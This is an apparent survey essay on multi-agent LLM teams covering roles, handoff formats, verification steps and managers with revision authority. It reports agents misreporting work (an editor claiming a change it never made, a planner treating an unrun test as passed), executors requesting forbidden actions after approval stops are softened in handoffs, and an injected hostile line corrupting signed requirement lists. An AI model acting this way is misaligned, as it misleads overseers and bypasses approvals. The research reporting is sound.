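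It isn't clear why deleting roles was so harmful in ChatDev and harmless here. Qian and colleagues used GPT-3.5, so the models are years apart, but the difference in tasks probably matters at least as much. A competition problem specifies exactly what the solver must find, so a role has little to add, whereas "Create a snake game" leaves almost everything open, and a role description can fill in some of the gaps.

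How much a role helps seems to vary widely. Orogat, Rostam and Mansour (2026), in *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance*, measured how much a role improved an agent's F1, a score that drops for both wrong and missing answers. Holding the task and model fixed, they found gains from about zero to 58 points.

The wording of an agent's instructions can matter a lot for weaker models. In a trip-planning task run by Orogat and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini never used a tool that its instructions described as optional, and it didn't produce a valid plan. When the instructions named the tool as the way to get prices, it used the tool and completed the task. Claude Opus 5, a much newer model, used the tool with either wording.

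All of these roles consist of text, so any copy of the model can take on any of them by reading a different prompt. Developers can make roles harder to exchange by training a separate copy of the model for each one. *Stronger-MAS* (2025) trained two copies of a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, together, one for planning and one for using tools. The pair solved 96% of a set of planning tasks, but 6% after they swapped roles.

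### The reviewer's right to say no

In Yang and colleagues' experiment, assigned roles made teams less likely to recover from a wrong first answer in all five combinations of model and benchmark. With gemma-4 on Omni-MATH, the team without roles went on to solve 61% of the problems it had first got wrong, against 22% for the team with roles. Final accuracy was 92.1% without roles and 84.6% with them.

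Most of the gap seems to come from the reviewer's right to withhold an answer. On the problems that each team first got wrong, the gemma-4 team with roles submitted 1.27 answers per problem, compared with 3.20 for the team without roles. A team gets a verdict and a hint only when it submits, so a team that rarely submits gets little help. In 84 of 316 such cases, the gemma-4 team with roles never submitted anything, and the evaluator graded its answer only after the last cycle. With Llama-3.3, this happened in 205 of 276 cases.

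Yang and colleagues then kept every role prompt unchanged but submitted the team's answer in every cycle, whether or not the reviewer approved it. On 400 problems, the share of wrong first answers that the team corrected rose from 20% to 61%. The team without roles corrected 55% on the same problems, and the difference was not detectable. When they instead stopped the role-free team after the same number of verdicts as the team with roles, the gap between the two almost disappeared.

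An agent whose job is to criticise will probably find something to criticise, and here that deprived the team of its best source of information. This caution would often do less harm in practice, because few real tasks come with an evaluator that knows the answer and gives hints without penalty. If a submission is expensive or hard to undo, a reluctant reviewer could be worth having. Yang and colleagues also ran the forced-submission test only once, with one model, as a follow-up outside their pre-registered plan.

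They also tried enforcing the roles in software by giving the planner an output form with no field for a final answer. The planner then never gave a final answer, but between 8% and 17% of runs, depending on the model, ended unfinished after agents repeatedly broke the required format or the limits of their role. With those runs counted as failures, no model became significantly more accurate, and gemma-4 became slightly less accurate.

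### Letting agents choose their own roles

Dochkina (2026) makes a stronger claim in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, calling fixed roles for language-model agents an "anti-pattern". The evidence is more than 20,000 task runs with eight models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the open models DeepSeek v3.2 and GLM-5. The tasks are synthetic business problems at four levels of difficulty, from a security review to a conflict between a chief executive, a legal department and a finance chief.

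A separate model judged each solution, giving 1 to 4 points for each of four qualities:

Q = (accuracy + completeness + coherence + actionability) / 16

Scores can therefore range from 0.25 to 1. Dochkina compared four main protocols, which differ in how agents get their roles and what they can see when they start work.

| Protocol | How agents get their roles | Quality, 8 agents (GPT-4.1-mini) | Quality, 16 agents (Claude Sonnet 4.6) |
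|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | One agent assigns them for each task, then the others work in parallel | 0.640 | 0.767 |
| Sequential | Agents work in a fixed order, and each reads the finished work before it and picks a role or sits out | 0.724 | 0.875 |
| Broadcast | All announce the role they intend to take, then make a final choice | 0.510 | no figure |
| Shared | All choose at once, knowing only which roles agents took in earlier tasks | 0.503 | no figure |

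The 8-agent scores are averages over the two hardest levels, and the 16-agent scores cover only the second-hardest. Sequential also beat Coordinator on that level with DeepSeek v3.2 (0.829 against 0.738) and GLM-5 (0.800 against 0.713), as judged by GPT-5.4. Sequential's lead with Claude is about 1.7 points out of 16 on the judge's scale.

This is decent evidence for the Sequential protocol, but not against fixed roles, because the Coordinator team doesn't have them either. One agent assigns new roles for every task. The team's members also work in parallel and can't read each other's results, while each agent in the Sequential team reads everything that came before. That difference alone could explain the gap. Agents also choose their own roles in Broadcast and Shared, the two protocols that scored worst. Settling the question would require comparing Sequential with a team that has a fixed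 order and roles set by its developer, as in MetaGPT. Dochkina didn't make that comparison.

Only one test directly compares fixed and free roles, using eight agents and a different protocol that Dochkina calls free-form. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.594 with free roles and 0.574 with fixed ones, a difference of about a third of a point out of 16. GLM-5 scored 0.519 with free roles and 0.574 with fixed ones. Dochkina concludes that only strong models benefit from freedom, but the test included only one model that did better with free roles and one that did worse. GLM-5 also did well when it chose its own roles in the Sequential protocol, so having finished work to read may matter more than who picks the role.

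Dochkina also reports that eight agents invented 5,006 different role names during the experiments, and takes this as a sign that agents adopt roles for the task at hand. But a new name doesn't show that an agent did anything new. Yang and colleagues checked what each agent had produced, and a similar check would be useful here. Dochkina acknowledges that model judges may favour long answers and that the tasks are artificial.

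### A quality that no role covers

Roles can also affect outcomes that no one on the team is assigned to handle. In *Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code*, Rabbi, Ling and colleagues (2026) tested whether programs discriminate. They wrote 343 tasks in which a function decides something about a person, such as whether the person is suitable to be a journalist. A test program then changes only one protected attribute, such as gender or religion, and the function counts as biased if its decision changes. One function accepted candidates with a journalism degree unless they were transgender.

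Rabbi and colleagues gave these tasks to FlowGen's waterfall team, running on GPT-3.5, and removed some of its roles. They report bias as a percentage of the programs that run, precisely enough to work out the number of programs each percentage represents.

| Team | Biased share of running programs | Biased | Don't run | Run, no bias found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four roles | 24.5% | 72 | 49 | 222 |
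| No tester | 20.8% | 53 | 88 | 202 |
| No architect or tester | 33.1% | 84 | 89 | 170 |
| No requirement engineer or tester | 37.0% | 78 | 132 | 133 |
| Developer alone | 36.0% | 119 | 12 | 212 |

The full team's programs that ran were biased less often than the lone developer's, although none of the four role descriptions mentions fairness. Rabbi and colleagues credit the requirement engineer, who writes down which facts about a person matter before the developer starts. They say that removing this role alone raised bias to 37%, but that team also lacked a tester. A better baseline is the team that lacked only a tester, where 20.8% of the programs that ran were biased. Also removing the requirement engineer raised that share to 37.0%, and removing the architect instead raised it to 33.1%.

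The team's advantage looks smaller in the program counts. It wrote 47 fewer biased programs than the lone developer, but 37 more that didn't run. The number that ran without any detected bias was almost the same, 222 for the team and 212 for the lone developer. Some of the reduction in bias may therefore come from programs that couldn't be tested for bias because they didn't run. A customer might still prefer the team's mistakes, because a crash is obvious and a biased decision may go unnoticed for years.

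Next, Rabbi and colleagues added a sentence to the role prompts telling the agent to consider fairness and avoid social bias. It didn't help.

| Who got the fairness sentence | Biased share of running programs |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 24.5% |
| Architect | 25.0% |
| Requirement engineer | 25.4% |
| Developer | 30.5% |
| Tester | 30.9% |
| Everyone | 31.1% |

Bias was just as high when only the developer or only the tester got the reminder, which doesn't fit Rabbi and colleagues' explanation that spreading responsibility over the whole team left nobody feeling responsible. The reminder more likely leads the model to consider gender or age and then write them into the code. Bias in GPT-3.5 working outside a team also rose, from 60.6% to 68.7%, when the prompt told it to be a fair and impartial developer and to think step by step. But Rabbi and colleagues ran each version of the team only once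 per task, and each version produced about 290 programs that ran, so a gap of six or seven points could be partly luck.

A role with a specific job worked better. In a separate team, also on GPT-3.5, one agent first sorts the task's facts into those the program needs and those it must not use. After the developer writes the code, a reviewer looks for forbidden facts and a repairer rewrites the program. Over three rounds, the share of biased programs fell from 48.4% to 16.9%, and the programs made better use of the facts they needed. The 48.4% was measured after the developer had received the sorted list, so most of the measured improvement came from the repairs, although Rabbi and colleagues argue that preventing bias early works better than repairing it late.

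Bias over employment status was the exception, falling only from 22.2% to 16.6%. Rabbi and colleagues suspect that the reviewer, like the developer, treats employment as a reasonable factor wherever income matters. Both agents run on the same model, and giving the reviewer a different role didn't give it different assumptions.

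## Structured messages and what is lost in handoffs

Dividing a job among roles creates handoffs, and a lot can be lost at each one because an agent decides what the next agent will read. *Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which Li and Wang (2026) tracked policy facts through a financial governance benchmark. None of the facts weakened when a single agent did all the work, but the rate of weakening was 85% when an orchestrator passed work to subagents on a 32-billion-parameter model.

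### Why a fixed format should help

An agent that writes free text chooses what to mention, and its reader can't see what it left out. For example, "Two-bedroom flat in Leeds, moving on 4 May" seems like a complete description of a removal job, even if the customer also mentioned three flights of stairs. A form with a field for stairs would make the omission visible. Software can also reject a message with an empty field before the next agent starts, and it can read a value from a field without interpreting a paragraph.

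MetaGPT's shared message pool is meant to limit how much information is lost or distorted when one agent relays another's message. Without it, an engineer might know the product manager's requirements only from the architect's account of them.

But a subscription can lose information too, because a role never sees a document that the developer didn't think it needed. A test engineer without a subscription to the requirements could check only whether the code runs as its author intended. *MASLab* reports a negligible effect for the pool, which suggests that retelling does little harm over so few steps.

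### Form, content and use

Suppose the removals company with the quoting agents adds a field for crew size to its form, because a move from a high floor without a lift needs three movers instead of two. A customer writes that she lives on the third floor of a building with no lift. The agent that reads her email correctly enters "3 movers required (third floor, no lift)" in the new field. But the pricing agent follows a sample quote in its instructions, which is for a crew of two. The checker confirms that the address, date and arithmetic are correct and sends the quote, so only two movers turn up.

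This handoff had the right form, because every field held the required kind of value. Its content was also right, because the field matched the customer's email and the company's rule. Content includes how binding a statement is, so "3 movers recommended" would have been wrong despite having the right number. The failure was in the handoff's use, because the pricing agent didn't act on what it received.

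Software can check form by itself. Checking content means going back to the email, and checking use means comparing the quote with the completed form. One line of code comparing the number of movers in the quote with the number in the field would have caught this mistake. If the first agent had entered "2 movers", the same check would have missed the error in the quote.

### Free text and JSON

Chen and colleagues used JSON, a text format with named fields that software can read, to measure the effect of format alone. In their tasks, an orchestrator reads a business request, for example about access to an IT system, and writes the handoff. Two workers each propose some of the settings, and a merging agent makes the final decision. Every request contains two binding requirements, some preferences, and distractions such as a withdrawn draft that looks like a rule.

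The main tests used Qwen3-8B, a small model, on 48 tasks. The results below are from runs in which nobody interfered with the messages. A decision counts as wrong if it breaks at least one requirement.

| Handoff | Correct decision | Wrong decision | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | 37.5% | 62.5% | 0% |
| JSON | 43.8% | 56.2% | 0% |
| JSON, with a model as checker | 35.4% | 18.8% | 45.8% |
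| Testable list, with code as checker | 47.9% | 14.6% | 37.5% |
| Perfect testable list, with code as checker | 60.4% | 0% | 39.6% |

These error rates are probably much higher than in ordinary work, because Chen and colleagues built every task so that when the key requirement goes missing, the most attractive decision is the wrong one.

Free text led to 30 wrong decisions and JSON to 27. A difference of three tasks could easily be due to chance. Chen and colleagues note that Wang and colleagues (2026) also found no reliable gain from JSON over free text.

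The format seemed to matter more in another set of runs, where a relay agent shortened each handoff to at most 120 words, with instructions to keep its format. Wrong decisions rose from 30 to 36 with free text but stayed at 27 with JSON. Presumably a sentence in a field called "requirements" is harder to mistake for background. This is the study's best evidence for the telephone-game argument, but it comes from 48 tasks and one small model.

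Adding a model as a checker cut wrong decisions from 27 to 9, but correct decisions also fell from 21 to 17. When the checker objected, the merger could repair its decision once, and if the checker objected again, the team gave up. The checker therefore mostly turned mistakes into refusals. That may be worthwhile for an access request, since a person can deal with a refusal.

The testable list is a stricter format. For each requirement, the orchestrator has to supply an exact quote from the request and a condition that code can test, such as a limit on the sum of two settings. Software discards any item whose quote isn't in the request. About 81% of the lists contained the key requirement in its correct form. Even so, 64.6% of the merger's first decisions broke a requirement, about as many as with free text. The team committed fewer wrong decisions only because the code caught most of them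 first.

Chen and colleagues then gave the team a perfect list to rule out errors in its content. They also signed the list to protect it against tampering, but this should matter little because nobody tampered with it. The team made no wrong decisions, but in 39.6% of runs it made no decision because the merger couldn't find settings that passed the check in two attempts. The merger may not have ignored the requirements. Qwen3-8B ran with its reasoning mode turned off, and finding several settings that satisfy every condition may have been too hard for it.

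Two somewhat larger models made few errors even without a checker. With plain JSON, gpt-oss-20b made one wrong decision in 36 tasks and gemma-4-12b made three. Chen and colleagues didn't test free text on these models without an attacker, so it's unknown whether JSON helped.

The testable list made both models perform worse, raising wrong decisions to four for gpt-oss-20b and six for gemma-4-12b. Correct decisions by gpt-oss-20b also fell from 97.2% to 63.9%, mainly because the orchestrator produced no usable list in eight of the 36 tasks. The software rejected every item in five of those tasks and couldn't read the output in the other three. These failures are displacement, since most of these runs had succeeded with the looser format.

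Some of the lists contained errors that no check of their form could detect. Of the 139 items that passed the software's checks with Qwen3-8B, 54 were preferences that the orchestrator had entered as binding requirements. Their quotes were genuine and their conditions were valid, but they led the team to refuse decisions that the user would have been happy with.

Deliberate interference has a similar effect. When a scripted relay altered the key requirement on its way to the merger, teams with an unsigned testable list made the wrong decision in 79.2% of runs, because the code checked the altered version. When the list had a digital signature, the software detected the change and the team refused to act in 47 of 48 runs. But a signature can't help if the list was already wrong when it was signed. Chen and colleagues added one hostile line to the request before the orchestrator read it, and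 wrong decisions with signed lists rose from 14.6% to 37.5% for Qwen3-8B and from 16.7% to 97.2% for gemma-4-12b. In each of those wrong decisions, the team used a corrupted list with a valid signature.

### How a stop becomes a caveat

Natural summarising can change how binding a requirement is without removing it. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a company that wants to send a vendor summary before a deadline. Sharing the summary outside the company requires a security review, and the approval is missing. A reviewer agent correctly flags this. The agent that writes the handoff mentions the approval but calls it a formality that shouldn't hold up the deadline. The last agent, the executor, acknowledges the missing approval and asks to send the summary anyway.

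Sun and colleagues ran 1,296 episodes of this kind with six model configurations. In every episode the reviewer had found the problem, so any loss happened afterwards. They described each stop with four fields: that it is a stop, what is missing, who can approve it, and what to do in the meantime. The executor saw the task and the handoff but not the policy. Its instructions were to treat an explicit stop as binding and to proceed despite a caveat.

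| Kind of handoff | Episodes | Stop weakened or lost | Forbidden action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop passed on directly | 192 | 0% | 0% |
| Compression that keeps the fields | 72 | 27.8% | 0% |
| Compression over several steps | 72 | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| A plan or deadline placed before the stop | 72 | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Repeated remarks that the risk is low | 72 | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Approval left for the next agent to sort out | 120 | 76.7% | 60.8% |

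Keeping the fields seems to have helped a lot. Even the 27.8% may overstate the damage, since a separate model that audited the same handoffs found a loss in only 2.8%. The field that most often went missing was the name of whoever could approve the action. However, the comparison with compression over several steps doesn't isolate the effect of the format. Sun and colleagues say that their kinds of compression also differ in the number of steps and in how the text frames the task. One model also wrote the whole chain in a single response, so the steps weren't done by separate agents.

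The percentages don't show how often stops weaken in normal work, because Sun and colleagues designed most of these handoffs to put pressure on the stop. The percentages also depend heavily on the model. Across all kinds of handoff, GPT-5.4-mini never requested a forbidden action, while DeepSeek's V4 Pro did in 43% of episodes without its reasoning mode and 58% with it.

To find out which part of a stop instruction mattered, Sun and colleagues repaired weak handoffs one field at a time and gave them to the executor. Without repairs, the executor requested the forbidden action in 81.2% of runs. Adding the missing condition ("security approval has not been granted") lowered the rate only to 73.4%, while adding just a label marking the instruction as a stop lowered it to zero. This suggests that a handoff form needs a field for whether something is binding, and that a general field for notes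 or open issues is not enough.

The executor's instructions made this result more likely, because they told it to obey stops and disregard caveats. Still, the result shows that a receiver can act on a well-labelled field almost every time when it only has to choose from a short list of actions. Perfect labels were not enough for Chen and colleagues' merger, which had to work out a combination of settings.

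An executor can also make better use of a handoff whose content stays bad. In another test, Sun and colleagues left 64 weak handoffs unchanged and ran each one twice, and the executor requested the forbidden action in 85.2% of runs. Adding an instruction to check for authorisation cut this to 1.6%, although 95.3% of the handoffs still had a weakened stop. Restoring all four fields instead cut it to zero and raised the share of runs in which the executor recognised the stop from 6.2% to 99.2%.

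The extra instruction and the repaired handoff look almost equally good when judged only by the final action. But the instruction leaves the handoff itself weak, so a third agent that receives it without the instruction is likely to make the mistake that the executor avoided.

### Notes for a coding agent that takes over

Information lost in a handoff matters less when the receiving agent can look it up. KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, tested this on 75 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs. They interrupted a coding agent at fixed points, such as its first edit or first test result, and gave the unfinished work to a successor, producing 181 handoffs. The first agent always ran on Qwen3.6-27B, and the successor ran on Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma 4 31B or Devstral Small 2.

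All successors received the original task and the software in its current state. Some received nothing else. Others also got the first agent's full trace, a model's free-form summary of it, or structured notes with fixed fields for changed files, test evidence, remaining uncertainties, and what might need undoing. Software filled in some of these fields directly from the logs.

The table gives the share of tasks solved, with the median number of steps (model actions and tool results) in brackets.

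| Successor receives | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma 4 31B | Devstral Small 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software only | 46.4% (99) | 42.5% (49) | 34.3% (175) |
| Full trace | 52.5% (41) | 49.2% (21) | 49.2% (73) |
| Free-form summary | 51.4% (53) | 44.2% (33) | 43.6% (123) |
| Structured notes | 50.8% (55) | 43.6% (39) | 44.8% (125) |

The structured notes and the summaries performed almost identically. Agents given the summaries solved one more of the 181 tasks with Qwen and Gemma, and agents given the structured notes solved two more with Devstral. Both kinds of notes came from the same trace and were about the same length, so KC and Budathoki changed the form of the message but probably not much of its content. They argue that fixed fields make notes easier to inspect, filter and reuse. That may well be true for people and software handling the notes, but the experiment didn't measure it.

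Successors given any account of the earlier work took 20% to 59% fewer steps than those given only the software, and read 42% to 63% fewer tokens over the whole run. The improvement in solved tasks was smaller. It was statistically significant with all three models for the full trace, but only with Devstral for the two kinds of notes.

In 61 of the 181 handoffs, the first agent had already fixed the problem and the successor only had to avoid breaking it, which also slightly inflates the solved rates for every version. In the 110 ordinary unfinished cases, successors given only the software solved 13.6% to 23.6%, depending on the model, and the best kind of handoff raised this to between 23.6% and 28.2%.

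The full trace, which has essentially no set format, did as well as or better than the notes on nearly every measure. But it made the successor's first prompt much longer, with a median of 87,000 characters compared with about 10,000 for either kind of notes. That length is manageable for a task of a few hours, and the successor more than makes up for it later by not repeating work. A team that works for weeks soon can't pass on everything, so somebody has to decide what to leave out.

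A coding agent that gets poor notes can still open the files and run the tests, and KC and Budathoki told successor agents to treat the notes as evidence to verify. Sun and colleagues' executor couldn't read the policy, so it couldn't recover anything lost in the handoff. A strict format probably helps more when the receiving agent can't check the source.

### Passing on the code and the error messages

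A team can also improve its handoffs by requiring agents to include more information. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Systematically Fail at Cloud Root Cause Analysis?*, studied a two-agent team on OpenRCA, a benchmark of 335 failures in large web services. The team has to work out which component failed, when and why, from 68.5 gigabytes of measurements and logs. A controller reasons about the problem and sends instructions to an executor, which writes and runs code and sends back a summary. Both the instructions and the summary are in ordinary language, and neither agent can see the other's intermediate work.

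Kim and colleagues ran the benchmark with five models, for 1,675 runs, and had Claude Opus 4.5 look for failures, checking every label themselves. They found three kinds of communication failure. In 18.8% of the steps they counted, the executor's code didn't do what the controller had asked. In 8.3%, the controller repeated an instruction that had already failed, apparently because it didn't know about the failure. In 3.4%, it misunderstood what the executor's results represented. (The counts imply a base of about 2,150 steps, though all the runs together had about 18,600, so these may be rates for only part of the data.)

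They then changed what each message had to contain. The executor now returned its code and complete output, including error messages, along with its summary. The controller sent its full analysis, the overall goal and part of the previous output along with its instruction. Communication failures fell with all four models they tested, by about 15 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4 and 14 with GPT-5 mini. Kim and colleagues report that accuracy also improved.

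The new protocol still consists largely of free text, so the improvement comes from better content. The controller can read the code and see that it answers the wrong question, and can learn from an error message not to try the same thing again. This is compatible with Cemri and colleagues' argument that message standards alone don't fix inter-agent misalignment.

Better messages could prevent only some of this team's failures. In the most common failure, which occurred in 71.2% of runs, the controller misread data it had received. In 63.9% it never looked at a relevant component or measurement. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, communication failures were almost absent from the start, but the team still got only 12.5% of the incidents completely right, the best result of the five models.

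Kim and colleagues report that richer communication worked and prompt changes alone did not, but they tested the prompt changes on the controller's reasoning failures, not on communication. They used Claude Sonnet 4 and 70 incidents from a banking service. One prompt described the common mistakes and told the controller to avoid them. The controller acknowledged the warnings and made the same mistakes.

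The other prompt gave the controller a template that required an explicit hypothesis for every category of measurement. The template was a required format like those for handoffs, but the agent filled it in for its own use. The controller wrote hypotheses about categories it used to skip, such as memory use, but it misread the data about as often as before and its diagnoses were no better.

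## Verification steps and the power to send work back

Work can be wrong even when every handoff is complete. The controller in the cloud-diagnosis team, for example, kept misreading data that had reached it intact. Most procedures therefore include a check, and some also let an agent send work back.

### Reading, running and using the work

In a review, a model reads the work and judges whether it looks right. In an execution check, a program runs the work and reports crashes, error messages and failed tests. In a goal test, someone uses the result as the customer would and checks whether it does what the customer wanted.

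Suppose a team writes a snake game in which the snake passes through its food. A reviewer may miss that no code makes the snake grow. An execution check that starts the game and waits for errors will pass it, because nothing crashes. A goal test that steers the snake into the food will catch the fault.

| Check | What it can catch | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Review | Missing features, placeholders, misread requirements | Faults that appear only in use, and mistakes the reviewer's own model would make |
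| Execution check | Crashes, wrong names, results that fail a test | Wrong results that no test covers |
| Goal test | Working programs that do the wrong thing | Anything the customer wanted but nobody wrote into the test |

In one trace published by Cemri and colleagues, a HyperAgent team was repairing Flask, a Python tool for building websites. The editor reported that it had changed a function to accept a new option. The executor then ran a test script, which failed because the function didn't recognise the option. The editor had never made the change, and a reviewer who read only the editor's report would have had no reason to doubt that report.

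In another trace, an AG2 team had to work out how much a woman spent on an aquarium. She bought 20 fish, but the problem never gives their price. The agent's code set the cost of the fish at $20, ran without an error and printed a total of $43. The arithmetic was right, so running the code again would have given the same wrong answer.

An execution check also works only if an agent runs it. While another HyperAgent team was working on a plotting library, the executor said the output it had shown was just an example, but the planner thanked it for running the test and treated the test as passed.

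### MetaGPT's loop of writing, running and repairing

The first versions of MetaGPT relied on review, but Hong and colleagues found that the reviews overlooked errors, so they added a step they call executable feedback. The engineer agent writes code from the requirements and the design, then writes and runs unit tests for it. If the tests pass, it moves on to the next task. If they fail, it compares the code with the requirements, the design and its record of earlier attempts, repairs the code and runs the tests again, for up to three retries.

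| | Without the loop | With the loop |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, problems solved | 81.7% | 85.9% |
| MBPP, problems solved | 82.3% | 87.7% |
| Executability (1 to 4) | 3.67 | 3.75 |
| Human corrections per program | 2.25 | 0.83 |
| Lines of code per program | 194.6 | 251.4 |
| Tokens per program | 24,613 | 31,255 |
| Running time per program (seconds) | 503 | 541 |

The gains are 4.2 points on HumanEval and 5.4 points on MBPP, or about 7 problems out of 164 and 23 out of 427. The HumanEval gain is weak evidence because when Hong and colleagues ran GPT-4 alone five times with the same settings, its best and worst scores were also 4.2 points apart. The MBPP gain is harder to attribute to chance because MBPP has many more problems.

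The lower half of the table covers the seven SoftwareDev tasks. Human corrections fell by almost two-thirds, but executability rose by only 0.08, which over seven programs adds up to about half a grade on one of them. The corrections were for problems like failed imports, which usually stop a program as soon as it reaches the faulty line, so an engineer that runs its code will find them. Executability was already close to the maximum of 4, so it had little room to improve. Any remaining faults were probably in how the games played, which the engineer's own tests may not cover.

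The loop used 27% more tokens and took 38 seconds longer, but it saved a person between one and two corrections per program. This is worthwhile if the person's time has any value.

The loop's weakness is that the engineer writes both the code and the tests. If it has misunderstood the request, its tests will probably repeat the misunderstanding. The tests written by MetaGPT's separate test engineer aren't obviously better. In the worked example, where the user asked for an app to draw an image, the test engineer wrote two tests for the colour picker. One checks that the starting colour is black, and the other sets the colour to white and checks that it is now white. Both could pass even if the app can't draw. As printed, the test file would also crash when run by itself, because the line that imports the colour picker is commented out.

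### Why reviewers pass bad work

Cemri and colleagues describe a chess program by ChatDev that went through the team's review phases and was still unusable. It compiled but had runtime bugs, and the agents had not tested it against the rules of chess. A quick run may miss such bugs, because a chess program can start, draw its board and wait for a move without reaching the faulty code.

The reviewers knew enough about chess. Cemri and colleagues chose fairly easy ProgramDev tasks, with plenty of solutions and descriptions online, and any model that can write a chess program was trained on text that repeats the rules many times. But the team never observed this particular program breaking those rules.

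Many of the checkers in the traces checked only surface features, such as whether the code compiled or still contained "TODO" comments, despite prompts to verify thoroughly. One likely reason is that these questions are easy to answer from the text alone. To check whether a chess program lets a bishop jump over a pawn, an agent has to set up a position and try the move, which the procedure did not require.

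Writing tests doesn't solve this if the tests are as shallow as the reviews. MetaGPT's code listing for a chess program has rules for how pawns move, followed by a comment where the rules for the other pieces should go. The team's five tests each place a knight, bishop, rook, queen or king on the board, move it once, and pass if the program accepts the move. None checks that the program rejects an illegal move, so a program that let any piece go anywhere would pass them all. If the test board has its pawns in their starting places, four of the five moves are illegal because a pawn is in the way.

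Reviewers sometimes reject a correct answer. In a trace from a peer-review team, the problem asks how many hours of work remain for a painter who has 12 rooms to paint at 7 hours each and has finished 5. One agent answered 14 hours. It then reviewed another agent's correct answer of 49 hours and rated its confidence in its own feedback at 10 out of 10. It agreed with the other agent's steps but claimed to have found a calculation error, saying that the sum should be 84 − 35 = 49 instead of 84 − (7 × 5) = 49, which is the same calculation. The reviewer kept its own answer of 14.

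### When a check helps

A check can improve the work only if it brings in information that the producer didn't have, and only if someone can act on that information. A simple calculation shows how the two requirements combine. Let p be the share of results that are right before the check. The checker objects to a share c of the wrong results, and revision repairs a share r of those. It also objects to a share f of the right results, and revision spoils a share b of those. The share of right results then changes by

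(1 − p) × c × r − p × f × b

The gap between c and f measures how informative the checker's objections are about the work. If the two are equal, the objections are no more informative than random ones. The share r measures how well the producer can use an objection.

Suppose the removals company's agents get 60 out of 100 quotes right. The checker objects to 20 of the 40 wrong quotes, and the pricing agent fixes 8 of them. It also objects to 12 of the 60 right quotes, and the pricing agent changes 6 of those into wrong ones. The company gains 2 right quotes for every 100, which may not cover the cost of the checking. If the company switches to a better model that gets 90 quotes right, and the other rates stay the same, the checker leads to 2 repairs and 9 spoiled quotes, a net loss of 7, because there are fewer wrong quotes to fix and more right ones to spoil.

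Running the code is a good check by this calculation. Working code seldom crashes, so f is low unless the tests are wrong, and an error message usually identifies the line that failed, which raises r. This fits the results for FlowGen's waterfall team, whose performance fell far more when testing was removed than when code review was removed.

The evaluator in Yang and colleagues' experiment provided even better information, but it helped little whenever the reviewer withheld the team's answer.

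### A manager who can order revisions

Reports, plans and analyses usually can't be checked against an answer key or by running them. Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand (2026), in *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams*, tested what happens when a manager can order revisions of this kind of work.

The teams write business reports on gaming laptops from product specifications and Amazon customer reviews. Each team has a manager and four other agents. A researcher gathers the material, an analyst looks for patterns, a writer produces the report, and a critic reviews it with a tool that compares claims against the source material. These four agents work from a shared record, called a blackboard, to which each adds its output.

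In the flat team, the manager passes work forward and may comment, but the other agents don't have to act on the comments. The run ends after the critic's review. In the hierarchical team, the manager reads the whole blackboard after every step and can order an agent to redo its work, up to twice per run. The run ends when the critic approves the report or the manager decides to stop.

Agachan and colleagues had both kinds of team report on 43 laptops, each with at least five reviews, for a total of 86 runs. They filled the roles at random from five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3.1-Pro, and kept the same assignment for both reports on a laptop. The worker prompts, tools and data were also identical, so differences between laptops or models can't explain a difference between the two teams.

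The same five models then rated every report from 1 to 5. The writing clarity score combines structure, coherence and conciseness, and the utility score combines the other three qualities in the table.

| Average per report | Flat | Hierarchical |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | 4.62 | 4.64 |
| Coherence | 4.56 | 4.47 |
| Conciseness | 4.18 | 3.98 |
| Actionability | 5.00 | 4.98 |
| Root cause analysis | 4.45 | 4.31 |
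| Strategic depth | 4.70 | 4.56 |
| Hedging words per 1,000 words | 3.30 | 5.03 |
| Tokens used | 49,370 | 74,781 |
| Running time (seconds) | 210 | 282 |

The flat team scored about 0.09 points higher on both utility and writing clarity. Agachan and colleagues report a Cohen's d (the average difference between paired reports divided by the standard deviation of those differences) of 0.42 for utility and 0.34 for writing clarity, which are modest effects. If the two teams were equally good, a utility gap at least this large would occur by chance in about one in a hundred experiments (p = 0.009). The evidence for the gap in writing clarity is weaker (p = 0.030), and dropping any one of three judges makes that gap statistically insignificant.

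The hierarchical team used 51.5% more tokens and took 34% longer. It gained nothing in return on any of the overall measures.

The lower scores seem to come from the revisions. The hierarchical writer's first drafts were no different from the flat team's reports in length, vocabulary range or hedging. In the 31 runs where the writer revised its draft, hedging words such as "may" and "possible" rose from 3.5 to 5.4 per 1,000 words. The median revision kept 88% of the previous text, and none was a substantial rewrite; the writer mostly softened its claims and added a few qualifications. Agachan and colleagues interpret this as sycophancy, the tendency of language models to give in to criticism whether or not it is justified.

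Each revision order was also associated with a 0.14-point drop in writing clarity. But the manager chose which work to send back, so weak drafts may have received more orders. The drop halves when three runs are excluded in which the manager asked for a third revision and the limit blocked it. In the 11 runs where the manager never ordered a revision, the hierarchical team scored slightly higher than the flat one, though with so few runs this could easily be chance.

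The hierarchical reports had 53% more hedging words per 1,000 words, but the difference was small in absolute terms, at about six per report instead of four. More hedging isn't necessarily worse. The researchers had collected only about ten reviews per laptop, and the judges were told to give top marks for root cause analysis to reports that traced at least two major flaws to causes such as manufacturing or design. With so little evidence, it is often more accurate to say that something "may" be the cause. Agachan and colleagues concede that their word count can't distinguish sensible caution from evasion, and they didn't check whether the analysis in the reports was true.

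Human judgments did little to settle the matter. Two people compared the reports for 20 laptops without knowing which team had written them. Leaving out ties, they preferred the flat team's report in 21 of 39 choices. One rater chose it 14 times out of 20 and the other 7 times out of 19.

The experiment changed more than the manager's authority. The flat team's manager saw only the latest piece of work, while the hierarchical team's manager saw everything. The flat team could also never produce a second draft, so its critic reviewed a report that nobody was going to change, and the team could have skipped that step to save tokens. The experiment therefore compared a single draft with supervised revision. It doesn't show how the writer would have used the same criticism as optional advice.

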